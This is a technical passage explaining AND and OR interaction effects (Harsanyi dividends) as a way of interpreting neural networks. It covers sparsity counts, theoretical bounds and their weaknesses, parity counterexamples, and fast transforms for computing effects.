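I_or(S) = −Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |L|} f(N∖L)

For a single region i, it gives f(N) − f(N∖{i}), the drop in output when that region alone is masked. For a pair, it gives

I_or({i, j}) = f(N∖{i}) + f(N∖{j}) − f(N) − f(N∖{i, j})

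With two eyes, each eye has an OR effect of 0, and the pair has an OR effect of 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. With the ten sky patches, the whole group has an OR effect of 1, and the other 1,022 non-empty subsets have OR effects of 0.

The formula for an AND effect masks everything outside the group, whereas the formula for an OR effect keeps it visible. OR effects of small groups are therefore computed from nearly complete pictures, which are less likely to distort the network's output than nearly empty ones.

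Redundancy can still go undetected if some regions are never masked. In the 2026 procedure with 25 feature blocks, 15 always remain visible. If one of those shows enough sky on its own, masking the other sky patches does not change the output, and the rule produces neither AND nor OR effects for those patches.

### Swapping shown and masked

"At least one eye is visible" is the opposite of "both eyes are masked". An OR effect can therefore be rewritten as an AND effect in a game that regions join by being masked. Let g(L) = f(N∖L) be the output when exactly the regions in L are masked. Then

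I_or(S) = −Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |L|} g(L)

This is the ordinary alternating sum applied to g, with a minus sign because masking the whole group removes the effect. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) describe the same swap in terms of pixel values. They treat a region as present when it has the baseline value and absent when it has its original content.

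Replacing AND effects with OR effects can also make a description less compact. A rule that requires all ten regions has one AND effect but 1,023 nonzero OR effects. For the dog's head, the absolute values of the AND effects sum to 4.0, while those of the OR effects needed to describe the same eight outputs sum to 13.2.

Other types of terms have similar weaknesses. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) points out that an AND of d variables needs all 2^d terms of a Fourier expansion, in which each term depends on whether the number of active variables in a group is odd or even. Whether a network's behavior looks simple therefore depends partly on which type of term is used to describe it.

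### Splitting the output into two parts

A network may need all regions of one group and any region of another, so Li and Zhang use both kinds of effect together. They split every output into two parts:

f(T) = f_and(T) + f_or(T)

f_and(T) = ½ f(T) + γ_T

f_or(T) = ½ f(T) − γ_T

Each masked image has one adjustable number γ_T, so ten regions give 1,024 of them. Applying the AND formula to the first part gives the AND effects, and applying the OR formula to the second part gives the OR effects. Running the network on an image shows only the sum of the two parts, not each part separately.

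Any choice of the γ_T reproduces every output exactly, as Chen and colleagues prove. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give a similar proof. A further rule must therefore select one split, and the usual rule is to make the total absolute effect as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues state the problem as

minimize Σ_{S ⊆ N} ( |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| )

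subject to |h(T) − f(T)| ≤ ε for every T ⊆ N

where h(T) is the sum of all effects triggered when the regions in T are visible. Penalizing absolute values tends to push many effects to exactly zero, as in the statistical method known as the Lasso.

The tolerance ε allows a small mismatch on each masked image. Zhang and colleagues set it to 2% of the average absolute difference between the outputs on the intact and fully masked inputs. Li and Zhang had suggested 5% of the difference for the individual input, and Ren, Gao and colleagues used 4%. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) also uses the individual input's difference, at 2%. Using the average can make the tolerance relatively large for images that the network responds to weakly. If the average difference is 5, a 2% tolerance is 0.1, which is 10% of the difference for an image whose own difference is 1.

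The tolerance exists because small fluctuations in the output can add up to large effects. For the same reason, it gives the fitting procedure much more freedom with large groups. Changing each output by up to 2% of the total gain can shift a pair's AND effect by up to 8% of that gain, because the pair's formula contains four outputs. For a group of ten, the formula contains 1,024 outputs, and the shift can exceed 20 times the gain. If a fitted explanation lacks large high-order effects, the tolerance may therefore be part of the reason.

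### What the split gains

The next table shows the results of applying the objective, with no tolerance, to the four invented eye-and-nose networks from earlier sections, including the one where the two regions cancel each other. The fully masked output is 0 in each network.

| How the regions act | Outputs: eye, nose, both | AND effects alone: eye, nose, pair | Smallest total with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
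| Only the pair has an effect | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 | pair AND 4 |
| Either one is enough | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, −4 | pair OR 4 |
| Each cancels the other | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, −4 | pair OR 2, pair AND −2 |
| Each adds its own share | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 0 | eye 2, nose 2; or pair AND 2, pair OR 2 |

With AND effects alone, the redundant pair of regions and the conflicting pair both have an effect of −4. Using both AND and OR effects distinguishes them. The redundant pair has only a positive OR effect, while the conflicting pair also has a negative AND effect that cancels the OR effect when both regions are visible.

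The split also makes partial redundancy easier to read. If either eye alone gives an output of 1 and both together give 1.4, the AND effects are 1 for each eye and −0.6 for the pair. The split can instead give 0.4 to each eye and an OR effect of 0.6 to the pair, which separates what each eye adds from what either one can supply.

OR effects do not simplify every rule. The majority function, which requires at least two of three regions, has the same OR effects as AND effects (1 for each pair and −2 for the triple), and no mixture of the two brings the total absolute effect below 5.

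### Equally concise explanations that disagree

The last row of the table shows the main drawback of the split. The eye and nose act independently, but an AND effect of 2 and an OR effect of 2 describe them just as well. The OR effect alone gives 2 when one region is visible, and the two effects add up to 4 when both are visible. This description has the same number of effects and the same total absolute effect as the one with two independent effects, so the objective doesn't favor either.

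The dog's head has the same ambiguity. Its original effects were 0.5 for the eye, 1.0 for the nose and 1.0 for the pair. An alternative gives 0 to the eye, 0.5 to the nose, 0.5 to the pair as an OR effect and 1.5 to the pair as an AND effect. Both versions match all the outputs, and the effects in each add up to 2.5. The joint AND effect of the eye and nose is therefore 1.0 or 1.5, depending on which solution the computer returns.

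Single regions add a less harmful ambiguity. For a group of one, "all regions of the group are visible" and "at least one is visible" mean the same thing, so the fit can split the region's effect between an AND effect and an OR effect in any proportion.

Chen and colleagues give a Boolean example in which conciseness does decide between AND and OR effects. Their function adds three AND terms and one OR term, x₄ ∨ x₅. Since x₄ ∨ x₅ = x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅, AND effects alone can also express the function, but this takes six terms instead of four. The four-term version scores better on the objective.

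With a real network, they found much less agreement. They extracted effects twice from the language model BERT for the same film-review sentence, changing only the starting values of the γ_T. Among the 100 strongest effects of each kind, only 21% appeared in both runs.

Two runs that end with different effects have either found equally good solutions or stopped before reaching the minimum. More computation would fix only the early stopping. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to separate local minima with similar totals, but minimizing a sum of absolute values of linear expressions is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one.

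There is a way to check whether two fitted explanations really conflict. Every OR effect can be expanded into AND effects, which gives

I(S) = I_and(S) − (−1)^{|S|} Σ_{T ⊇ S} I_or(T)

for every nonempty group S. The left side is the original Harsanyi effect. If both explanations match the outputs exactly, they must lead back to the same I(S), however different they look. For the independent eye and nose, the alternative description gives 2 − 2 = 0 for the pair, so the apparent interaction disappears. With a tolerance, the results can differ because the two fits may reproduce slightly different outputs.

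### Fitting several networks together

Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to fit the effects jointly for several networks trained for the same task. For each group, the objective mainly penalizes the largest effect in any of the networks. Once a group has a large effect in one network, an effect in another adds little to the penalty, so the fit favors groups that the networks share.

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* uses a related method to compare a network before and after pruning removes some of its parameters. For each group, its loss sums the absolute values of the effects in the two networks, plus the largest positive effect and the size of the largest negative one. If a group's effects are 3 and 2, the loss is 5 + 3 = 8. If they are 3 and −2, it is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10.

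This makes comparisons more stable, since arbitrary differences between two splits no longer look like differences between networks. But it also builds a preference for agreement into the measurement, so the effects reported for one network can depend on which other network was fitted with it, even though its own outputs haven't changed.

### A projection of the network's logic

The outputs determined every effect in the original method, but in the AND-OR version different sets of effects can fit the same outputs, and the method chooses among them by favoring concise explanations. Ren, Li and colleagues had been wary of allowing such a choice. They declined to optimize the effects directly because the resulting numbers would lack the established meaning of Harsanyi dividends, and instead shortened their explanations by deleting weak effects.

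The AND-OR method keeps part of that meaning, because each set of effects still follows from a formula once the split is fixed. The method has also become common. For example, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) uses the same split, with a similar allowance for noise, to study fine-tuned language models.

Zhang and colleagues write that AND and OR effects are not the only way to represent what a network does. They describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto the space of such effects, and say that the result is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. They also suggest regarding the effects as primitive patterns that the network encodes. Qin and colleagues go further and treat the effects as the patterns that make up a language model's internal logic, because the effects reproduce the model's outputs.

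The cautious description is easier to defend. If two different lists of effects reproduce the same outputs and are equally concise, we can't tell from those facts which list, if any, corresponds to the steps inside the network.

### The And-Or graph of 2023

Another way to shorten an explanation is to write the same effects more compactly. In the 2023 version of their paper, Ren, Li and colleagues arrange the strongest AND effects in a diagram called an And-Or graph. The input regions form the bottom layer. The layer above has a node for each group with a salient effect, and the root at the top adds up the effects of each group whose regions are all visible.

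Groups often share members, so the method finds recurring subgroups and gives each its own node. For example, if regions 5 and 6 appear together in several groups, they become a node β, and the group {4, 5, 6} becomes {4, β}. For the dog's head, the eye and nose could form one node, which would join the ear to form the triple.

Each new node makes the groups shorter to describe but adds an entry to the list of nodes. The method chooses nodes by the principle of minimum description length, which selects the description that takes the least information to write down. Nodes involved in stronger effects get shorter codes. The procedure keeps adding shared subgroups as long as the total description length falls. Its running time grows with the square of the number of groups. Merging does not change the effects or the output that the graph predicts.

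The graph contains no OR effects, despite its name. Its root, which Ren, Li and colleagues call a "noisy OR" node, only sums effects. Two interchangeable eyes would still appear as two effects of 1 and a pair effect of −1, and ten interchangeable sky patches would still need 1,023 effects.

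## How many groups carry the output

A list of effects is useful only if it is short. Ten regions form 1,023 groups, and in the earlier example, where any one of ten sky patches was enough, every group had an effect of the same size. Only measurement can show whether real networks produce lists this long or much shorter ones.

### Counts from current networks

The most recent counts, from August 2026, are by Zhang and colleagues. They extracted AND and OR effects, using the fit that favors concise explanations, from models for three kinds of data:

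| Data | Models | Samples | Input variables | Candidate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | VGG-16, ResNet-18, -34 and -50 | 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 feature blocks | 2,048 |
| Text | Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 | 100 sentences | 10 words or phrases | 2,048 |
| 3D point clouds | PointNet | 100 motorbikes | 9 parts | 1,024 |

For the language models, the output is the log odds of the next token, a word or piece of a word. An effect counts as salient if its absolute value exceeds 2% of the average absolute difference between the outputs on the intact and fully masked inputs. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient effects per sample. Even the highest average is less than 8% of 1,024 candidates and less than 4% of 2,048.

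The strengths of the effects followed a similar pattern in models of all sizes, although the largest Qwen model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity is not a byproduct of model size.

The threshold itself limits the number of salient effects. If all effects in each sample had the same sign, their absolute values would add up to the gain, so on average only about 50 could exceed 2% of it. The model with 79.1 salient effects must therefore have effects of both signs, and a count in the high hundreds would require a lot of cancellation between positive and negative effects.

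Effects below the threshold could still matter together. A thousand effects of 1% each would all go uncounted, yet they could add up to ten times the gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the 100 strongest effects for each sample, added a constant to remove the average error, and predicted the output on every masked input. They measured the fit by

R² = 1 − Σ (output − prediction)² / Σ (output − sample average)²

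which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction that always equals the sample's average output. R² was 0.997, give or take 0.002 across models. The typical error was thus about 5% of the typical variation in the output, so the remaining effects add little even in combination.

An R² near 1 is not very remarkable, because simple descriptions also score well. For the dog's head, the best additive description assigns 1.3 to the eye, 1.8 to the nose and 0.6 to the ear. Its R² over the eight masked images is 0.85 even though it contains no interactions, but it predicts 3.15 for the intact picture, where the true output is 4.0. With ten regions, two thirds of the 1,024 masked images show four, five or six regions, and only one shows all ten. A high R² therefore mainly reflects the fit on half-covered pictures and depends little on the fit for the one picture that the user wants explained.

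### Different thresholds, different counts

Earlier studies reported similar numbers but did not count the same thing. In 2023, Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient effects per sample in networks for images, tables and point clouds, using a threshold of 5% of the strongest effect in the sample. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, from 2026, gives 50 to 150 as the typical range and illustrates the sparsity of language models with 20 samples for each combination of model and dataset.

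A threshold tied to the strongest effect rises when one effect is unusually large, which lowers the count even if nothing else has changed. The choice of threshold also changes the count for the dog's head if we measure the output in probabilities. The strongest effect is 0.231, so a threshold at 5% of it is about 0.012 and leaves five salient effects. The gain is 0.482, so a threshold at 2% of it is just under 0.010 and adds a sixth, the effect of the eye, nose and ear as a group, which is 0.01003.

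These differences are small compared with the gap between 79 and 2,048. But because of them, a count of 30 in one study and 60 in another is not evidence that the second network is more complicated.

### The three assumptions of the 2024 proof

In a 2024 conference paper, Ren, Gao and colleagues tried to explain why networks should have few salient effects. Their proof depends only on how the output changes, on average, as more of the input becomes visible, so it doesn't assume any particular network architecture.

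Let ū(m) be the average of f(S) − f(∅) over all sets S of m regions. For the dog's head, ū(1) = 0.6, ū(2) = 1.53 and ū(3) = 4.0. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. No very high orders: groups of more than K regions have no effect, for some K smaller than n.
2. A rising average: ū(m) never decreases as m grows.
3. No steep fall under masking: if m′ ≤ m, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant.

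The argument for excluding high orders is that an AND effect of 100 regions would vanish as soon as any one of them was covered. Ren, Gao and colleagues regard such a fragile pattern as a sign of overfitting, meaning the network has memorized details of its training examples. A single region can still count against the class, as a cat's face does for "dog", because only the average over many masked images has to rise.

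The constant p describes how fast the output falls. Showing half of the regions preserves at least half of the gain if p is 1, and at least a quarter if p is 2. For the dog's head, p must be about 2.4, because masking a single region lowers the average output from 4.0 to 1.53.

### From averages to a number of effects

The proof next adds up the effects of all groups of the same size. Let A(k) be the total for groups of k regions, with positive and negative effects included. A random set of m regions contains a particular group of k with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

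ū(m) = Σ_k [ C(m, k) / C(n, k) ] · A(k)

In the dog's head example, the totals are 1.8 for single regions, 1.0 for pairs and 1.2 for the triple. With two regions visible, the formula gives ⅔ · 1.8 + ⅓ · 1.0 = 1.53, which is correct.

Because the average rises with m, every ū(m) is at least zero, and the limit on the fall means that ū(m) is at most m^p · ū(1). These linear equations relate the averages to the totals, so limits on the averages also limit the totals. Ren, Gao and colleagues show that each A(k) is at most of the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction that depends on the totals themselves.

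A small total does not yet mean few effects, because large positive and negative effects can cancel. Let η(k) be the share that survives this cancellation:

η(k) = Σ_{|S|=k} I(S) / Σ_{|S|=k} |I(S)|

If R(k) is the number of groups of k regions whose effects reach the threshold τ, then

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / ( τ · |η(k)| )

Dividing the total by the surviving share gives the sum of the absolute effects. The inequality therefore holds for any list of numbers, because if their absolute values add up to X, at most X/τ of them can have an absolute value of τ or more. The three assumptions are needed only to limit A(k), and they place no limit on η(k).

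An invented network shows how much the limit depends on η. Each of its ten regions adds 1 to the output. Half of the 252 groups of five regions also have an effect of +1, and the other half have an effect of −1. These group effects cancel in every ū(m), so they don't change the averages. The network still satisfies all three assumptions, with p = 1, but it has 262 effects of equal size. Ren, Gao and colleagues treat this kind of cancellation as a separate case, in which their limit becomes much weaker.

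The limit is also less informative when there are few regions. With ten regions and p = 1.5, n^p is about 32, and dividing by τ and η makes the limit larger still. There are only 45 pairs of regions, so the limit can hardly rule out that every pair has a salient effect. It becomes more informative as n grows, because the number of groups of k regions grows roughly as n^k.

Later papers from the same research group restate the result with different exponents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, write the bound as a multiple of n^κ/τ and report values of κ between 0.9 and 1.2. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* gives 1.9 to 2.2 for the corresponding exponent. For ten regions, n^κ is ten times larger at the upper end of the second range than at the upper end of the first.

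### The figures of 2024

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the assumptions on three language models, using ten words in each of 1,000 passages from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. They also counted the effects in a small network trained on tabular data about TV news. Each sample had 1,024 candidate effects.

| Model | Samples with a rising average | Salient effects | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
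| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |
| TV news network | – | 54.4 | 229.1 |

The threshold was 5% of the strongest effect for the language models and 10% for the TV news network. The constant p was around 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models, so their output fell fairly gradually under masking.

Samples without a rising average had more salient effects, averaging 43, 80 and 66 for the three language models. These are still small shares of 1,024, so sparsity does not require a rising average. The counts also varied widely. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, larger than the mean of 29, which implies that some sentences had several times the average number.

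Two choices made it easier for the models to meet the assumptions. Ren, Gao and colleagues kept only sentences for which the output on the intact input was at least 1, 2 or 3 above the output on the masked one, depending on the model, so the average was certain to end well above its starting point. They also set K to 9 when comparing with the bound, so the assumption of no very high orders excluded only the group of all ten words.

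The direct evidence that high-order effects are weak comes from effects extracted after small fluctuations were removed from the outputs. Removing these fluctuations can itself weaken high-order effects.

### Monotonicity and smoothness

Zhang and colleagues replaced the three assumptions with two criteria in 2026, and no longer assume that high orders are absent. They rescale the outputs so that f(∅) is 0 and f(N) does not exceed 1. The monotonicity criterion requires ū(k) to rise with every additional region. The smoothness criterion limits how abruptly the rise can speed up or slow down:

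| ū(k+2) − 2ū(k+1) + ū(k) | ≤ C/n

where C is a constant. The rescaled averages for the dog's head are 0, 0.15, 0.38 and 1. The average gain from one more region is 0.15 at first, then 0.23, then 0.62. The largest change between successive gains is 0.38, so the dog's head meets the smoothness criterion if C is at least 1.15.

The averages summarize 2^n outputs in n + 1 numbers, so a single unusual output tends to have little effect on them. With ten regions, ū(5) is the average output over 252 masked images. Zhang and colleagues report that the two criteria hold for the majority of samples in the models they tested. Estimating the averages takes little compute, since a random selection of masked images for each k is enough. Ren, Gao and colleagues had noted the same for their own assumptions.

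To derive a number of effects from the criteria, Zhang and colleagues find the smallest total effect that could produce a given sequence of averages. For each order, they use one total A(k) for the AND effects and another for the OR effects, and they require these totals to reproduce the sequence to within ε. M is the smallest possible sum of the totals' absolute values. OR effects help because they suit an average that rises quickly and then levels off, whereas AND effects suit one that rises slowly at first and then speeds up.

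The bound on the number of salient effects is

U = M / (η · ε)

Here η is the sum of the absolute totals divided by the sum of the absolute values of all individual effects. It is 1 if all effects of the same order and type have the same sign, and 0 if they cancel completely. The number ε is both the threshold for a salient effect and the permitted error on each masked image.

For each choice of n, C and ε, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that satisfy both criteria, calculated M for each, and reported the value that 95% of the sequences did not exceed. This value is not a worst case derived from the two criteria. Real networks may also produce some kinds of sequence far more often than a random draw does.

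### Cancellation decides how tight the bound is

Zhang and colleagues also measured the factor η and say they did not derive its distribution. The factor averaged 0.376 for the language models and 0.247 for the image models. It exceeded 0.1 in 96.6% of samples for the language models and 86.9% for the image models.

The bound depends on these values. M cannot be much below 1 if the output rises from 0 to 1. With M = 1 and ε = 0.02, the average η of the image models gives a bound of about 200 salient effects, and an η of 0.1 gives 500. About one in eight image samples had an η of 0.1 or less, so their bound is at least 500 of the 2,048 effects. The actual numbers of salient effects were much lower.

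To calculate η, we need the absolute values of all the effects, so we have to compute every effect before we can bound the number of salient ones. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why sparsity occurs than for predicting it in a new network. A network has few salient effects if its average output rises smoothly and its positive and negative effects mostly don't cancel. We can check how the average output rises without computing any effects, but we need the effects to check how much they cancel.

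In the invented network with 252 extra effects, η is 10/262, or about 0.04. The averages are perfectly smooth, and only the low η shows that the list of effects is long.

Heavy cancellation also occurs in real models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* followed language models through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task. Many of the effects that disappeared early on were high-order, meaning they involved many words, and about half were positive and half negative, so they largely canceled. As fine-tuning continued, many new high-order effects appeared that also largely canceled. A model's η can thus depend on when its training stopped.

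### Parity and periodic functions

Some functions have no short list of AND effects. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network whose output depends only on whether the number of visible regions is odd or even. Let the output be 1 if the number is odd and −1 if it is even. With an eye, a nose and an ear, the effects are as follows:

| Visible regions | Output | Effect of each such group |
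|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 |
| one | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| two | −1 | −1 − 2·1 − 1 = −4 |
| three | 1 | 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 |

In the alternating sum for a group of k regions, every output has the same sign as its coefficient if k is odd and the opposite sign if k is even. The terms therefore don't cancel, and the group's effect is 2^k for odd k and −2^k for even k. The effects still add up to the correct output, which for three regions is −1 + 3·2 − 3·4 + 8 = 1.

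With ten regions, all 1,023 groups have effects, and the effect of the full group is −1,024, although the output always stays between −1 and 1. With a threshold of 5% of the strongest effect, only 386 effects would count as salient, because the effect of every group of five or fewer regions falls below the threshold.

The averages are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, so they fail the monotonicity criterion at every second step. They also fail the smoothness criterion for any moderate C.

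Ren, Gao and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. It classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly. The constant p was between about 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. With p = 9.9, the guaranteed average output with half of the digits visible is only a thousandth of the full output, as expected, since nobody can tell the parity of ten digits from five of them.

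They argue that parity is not typical of classification. That is reasonable for photographs, where covering one patch rarely reverses the answer and covering a second rarely restores it. But parity is a simple rule that a Fourier expansion can express in one term. The long list, like the one for ten sky patches, comes from describing the rule with AND effects.

Periodic functions are another of their counterexamples. Suppose the output is the sine of a sum to which each visible region adds the same angle θ. The effect of a group of k regions is then at most (2 sin(θ/2))^k in absolute value. If θ is 90°, the output cycles through 0, 1, 0 and −1 as regions are added, and the effect of all ten regions is −32.

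If θ is only 0.1 radians, however, a pair's effect is at most 0.01 and a triple's is at most 0.001. All ten regions together then change the angle by 1 radian, less than a sixth of a cycle, and the sine rises smoothly over that range. A periodic function therefore needs a long list of groups only if masking moves its input through a large part of a cycle.

### Ten variables are few

Nearly all of these counts come from samples with nine or ten variables. Zhang and colleagues used 13 variables to check the two criteria on image networks, but not for the main count. A photograph has far more parts than that. For larger inputs, the important claim is that the number of salient effects grows much more slowly than the number of groups.

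Testing this claim requires measurements at more than one number of regions, n. Suppose a network has 79 salient effects with ten regions. If the number of effects grows as a power of n, starting from one effect at n = 1, it will be about 295 with twenty regions. If it grows exponentially, starting from one effect at n = 0, it will be 6,241.

Ren, Gao and colleagues varied the size of the regions on handwritten digits, using 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels, and found little change in sparsity. This suggests that the result does not depend on a particular patch size, but it does not show what happens when the number of regions increases.

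How the variables were chosen may also shorten the list. The researchers selected meaningful words or phrases for the language models and the most active feature blocks for the photographs, and left the rest of the input visible. Each reported effect is therefore a sum of effects from the full game. Opposite effects can cancel in such a sum, but nonzero effects can also add up to a larger one.

### The fit favors short lists

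The plain Harsanyi effects are one possible solution of the AND-OR fit, so if the fit finds the minimum total absolute effect, that total cannot be larger than the total for the plain Harsanyi effects.

Chen and colleagues compared fitted effects with plain Harsanyi effects on the same networks and found that the fitted effects were sparser. However, they counted every plain effect twice to make the two lists the same length. This doubles the number of plain effects above any threshold, so the comparison exaggerates how much the fitting increases sparsity.

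The count of 2,048 candidates is also misleading. AND effects alone can reproduce all the outputs, so 1,024 is a better number to compare with 79.

The older counts have this problem too. In 2024, Ren, Gao and colleagues counted only AND effects, but they first removed small fluctuations from the outputs in the way that made the effects sparser. So we can't tell from the counts alone how many salient effects the unadjusted network has.

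### Comparisons with untrained networks

A low count for a trained network would mean more if an untrained network of the same design had a high one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They followed image networks such as LeNet, AlexNet and VGG, and a few text and point-cloud networks, from random initialization to the end of training.

Before training, most of the total strength lay in medium-sized groups. The proposed explanation treats the effects as random noise of equal average size. Ten regions form 252 groups of five but ten groups of one, so medium-sized groups have the largest total strength. During the first phase of training, the effects of medium and large groups faded and those of small groups grew. In the second phase, effects of increasingly large groups appeared. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* found the same sequence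 in other networks.

These results show that training changes which groups have strong effects, and that the low-order effects of a trained network do not come from its architecture alone. But both papers plot the total strength of each order. A total of 10 at order five could come from five large effects or a hundred small ones, so the plots don't show whether the untrained networks had more salient effects than the trained ones.

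An untrained network's output probably changes little when its input is masked, so a threshold of 2% or 3% of the network's own gain would be so low that almost every effect could count as salient. A threshold relative to the strongest effect would avoid this.

A network can also be sparse because it has learned very little. Li and Zhang recolored a set of bird images so that every bird was blue and every background patch red. Networks trained on these images could rely on color alone, and in them groups of several regions contributed a smaller share of the total strength than in networks trained on the original images. Such a network would pass a test of sparsity without having learned anything about a bird's shape.

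Quanshi Zhang, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coauthored every study that supplied a count or a bound here. Other research groups have developed faster methods that rely on large effects being few, and where those methods predict masked outputs well, they indirectly support the claim. A more direct replication would count plain Harsanyi effects, without any fit, in a trained network and an untrained copy of it, using the same baseline and threshold rule for both.

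## Computing the effects when there are many regions

The studies that counted salient effects first computed every effect, which works for ten regions but not for hundreds. If only a few effects are large, a small share of the masked images might be enough to find them. Several research groups have based methods on this idea. Others estimate averages of the effects or design a network whose effects are easy to compute.

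### The fast Möbius transform

The exact computation begins by running the network on all 2^n masked images and storing the outputs in a list, with one entry for each set of visible regions. Then, for each region i in turn, it updates the entry for every set that contains i by subtracting the current entry for the same set without i. After the last region, the list contains the effects.

For the dog's head, the list changes as follows:

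| Set | Output | After the eye | After the nose | After the ear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eye | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| nose | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ear | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| eye, nose | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| eye, ear | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| nose, ear | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| eye, nose, ear | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The numbers in between have a meaning too. In the last row, 2.7 is what the eye adds when the nose and ear are visible, and 2.2 is the joint effect of the eye and nose when the ear is visible.

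Each region requires a subtraction for half of the sets, so the total is n·2^(n−1) subtractions, or 12 for three regions and 5,120 for ten. Computing each set's alternating sum separately would take 58,025 additions and subtractions for ten regions. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) likens the procedure to the fast Fourier transform, which also saves work by reusing partial results.

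### From ten regions to 784

The subtractions take almost no time compared with running the network. If the network takes a millisecond to process each masked image, 10 regions take about a second, 20 regions take 17 minutes and 30 regions take 12 days. Treating each of the 784 pixels in a 28×28 MNIST image of a handwritten digit as a region would require about 10^236 masked images and produce as many effects.

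Computing the effect of a single small group takes little computation, however many regions the picture has. A pair's effect requires four images, whether there are ten regions or 784. With 784 regions, the effects of all 306,936 pairs require only the 307,721 images in which at most two regions are visible. But there are 80 million groups of three regions and about 2.4 trillion groups of five, so the hard part is knowing which groups to compute.

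### Why errors grow with the size of the group

Outputs often contain small errors, for example because the network runs at low numerical precision or because the baseline is an average over a few random fillings. In a search for large effects, the many small effects that the search ignores also behave like noise.

These errors grow with group size, just as the effects of the purely random outputs did earlier. If the errors in the outputs are independent and have variance σ², the error in the effect of a group of k regions has variance 2^k·σ².

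Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give this amplification as their reason for working with Fourier coefficients instead. The Fourier expansion writes each output as

f(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N} (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} F(T)

so each term is added or subtracted depending on whether an even or odd number of the regions in T are visible. The coefficients are

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ_{S ⊆ N} (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} f(S)

Each coefficient is a signed average over all 2^n outputs and has an error variance of σ²/2^n. The terms are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different sign patterns averages to zero over all masked images, so the squared errors of the coefficients add up to the mean squared error of the outputs.

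A simple formula converts the coefficients into Harsanyi effects:

I(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T)

For the dog's head, F is 0.4 for the eye and nose together and −0.15 for all three regions. The pair's effect is therefore 4 × (0.4 − 0.15) = 1.0, and the triple's is −8 × (−0.15) = 1.2.

If we convert all the noisy Fourier coefficients, the error variance of an effect is again 2^k·σ². Using Fourier coefficients helps only because we can set the small ones, which are mostly noise, to zero before the conversion.

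This step can also remove real effects. Suppose we drop the triple's coefficient of −0.15 for the dog's head. No predicted output changes by more than 0.15, and R² over the eight masked images is still 0.985. But the triple's effect falls from 1.2 to 0, and the effect of the eye and nose rises from 1.0 to 1.6. Most tests of fast methods report R² on randomly masked inputs, but a high R² doesn't guarantee that the Harsanyi effects are right.

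### The Sparse Möbius Transform

Kang and colleagues (2024) search for Harsanyi effects directly with the Sparse Möbius Transform. They assume that only K groups have nonzero effects and that these groups are chosen at random from all possible groups. In a hypothetical picture with eight patches, for example, patches 1 and 2 might have a joint effect of 3, patches 2, 5 and 6 a joint effect of 2, and patch 7 an effect of 1.

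1. **Sort the effects into bins.** Mask and unmask patches 1 and 2 in every combination while keeping the other six visible. The output is 1 with both masked, 1 with only patch 1 visible, 3 with only patch 2 visible and 6 with both visible. The fast transform turns these outputs into 1, 0, 2 and 3. Each number is the sum of the effects of all groups that contain exactly those of the two patches. Keeping the background visible mixes effects, and here the mixing is useful because it sorts all 256 possible groups into four bins with four images.
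2. **Identify the group in each bin.** Repeat the four runs with another patch masked. Masking patch 5 lowers the bin for patch 2 from 2 to 0, so patch 5 belongs to the group. Masking patch 3 leaves the bin at 2, so patch 3 does not.
3. **Detect mixed bins.** If we vary patches 7 and 8 instead, the bin for neither patch contains 3 + 2 = 5. Masking patch 5 lowers it to 3. A bin with a single effect would have stayed at 5 or dropped to 0, so this one contains several.
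4. **Subtract what is known.** The effect of 3 is already known from the other set of runs. Subtracting it leaves 2, which is now a single effect that can be identified in the usual way. The method repeats this until it can't resolve any more bins.

The number of bins must be proportional to K, and identifying the groups takes n more maskings per bin, so the number of images grows as K·n.

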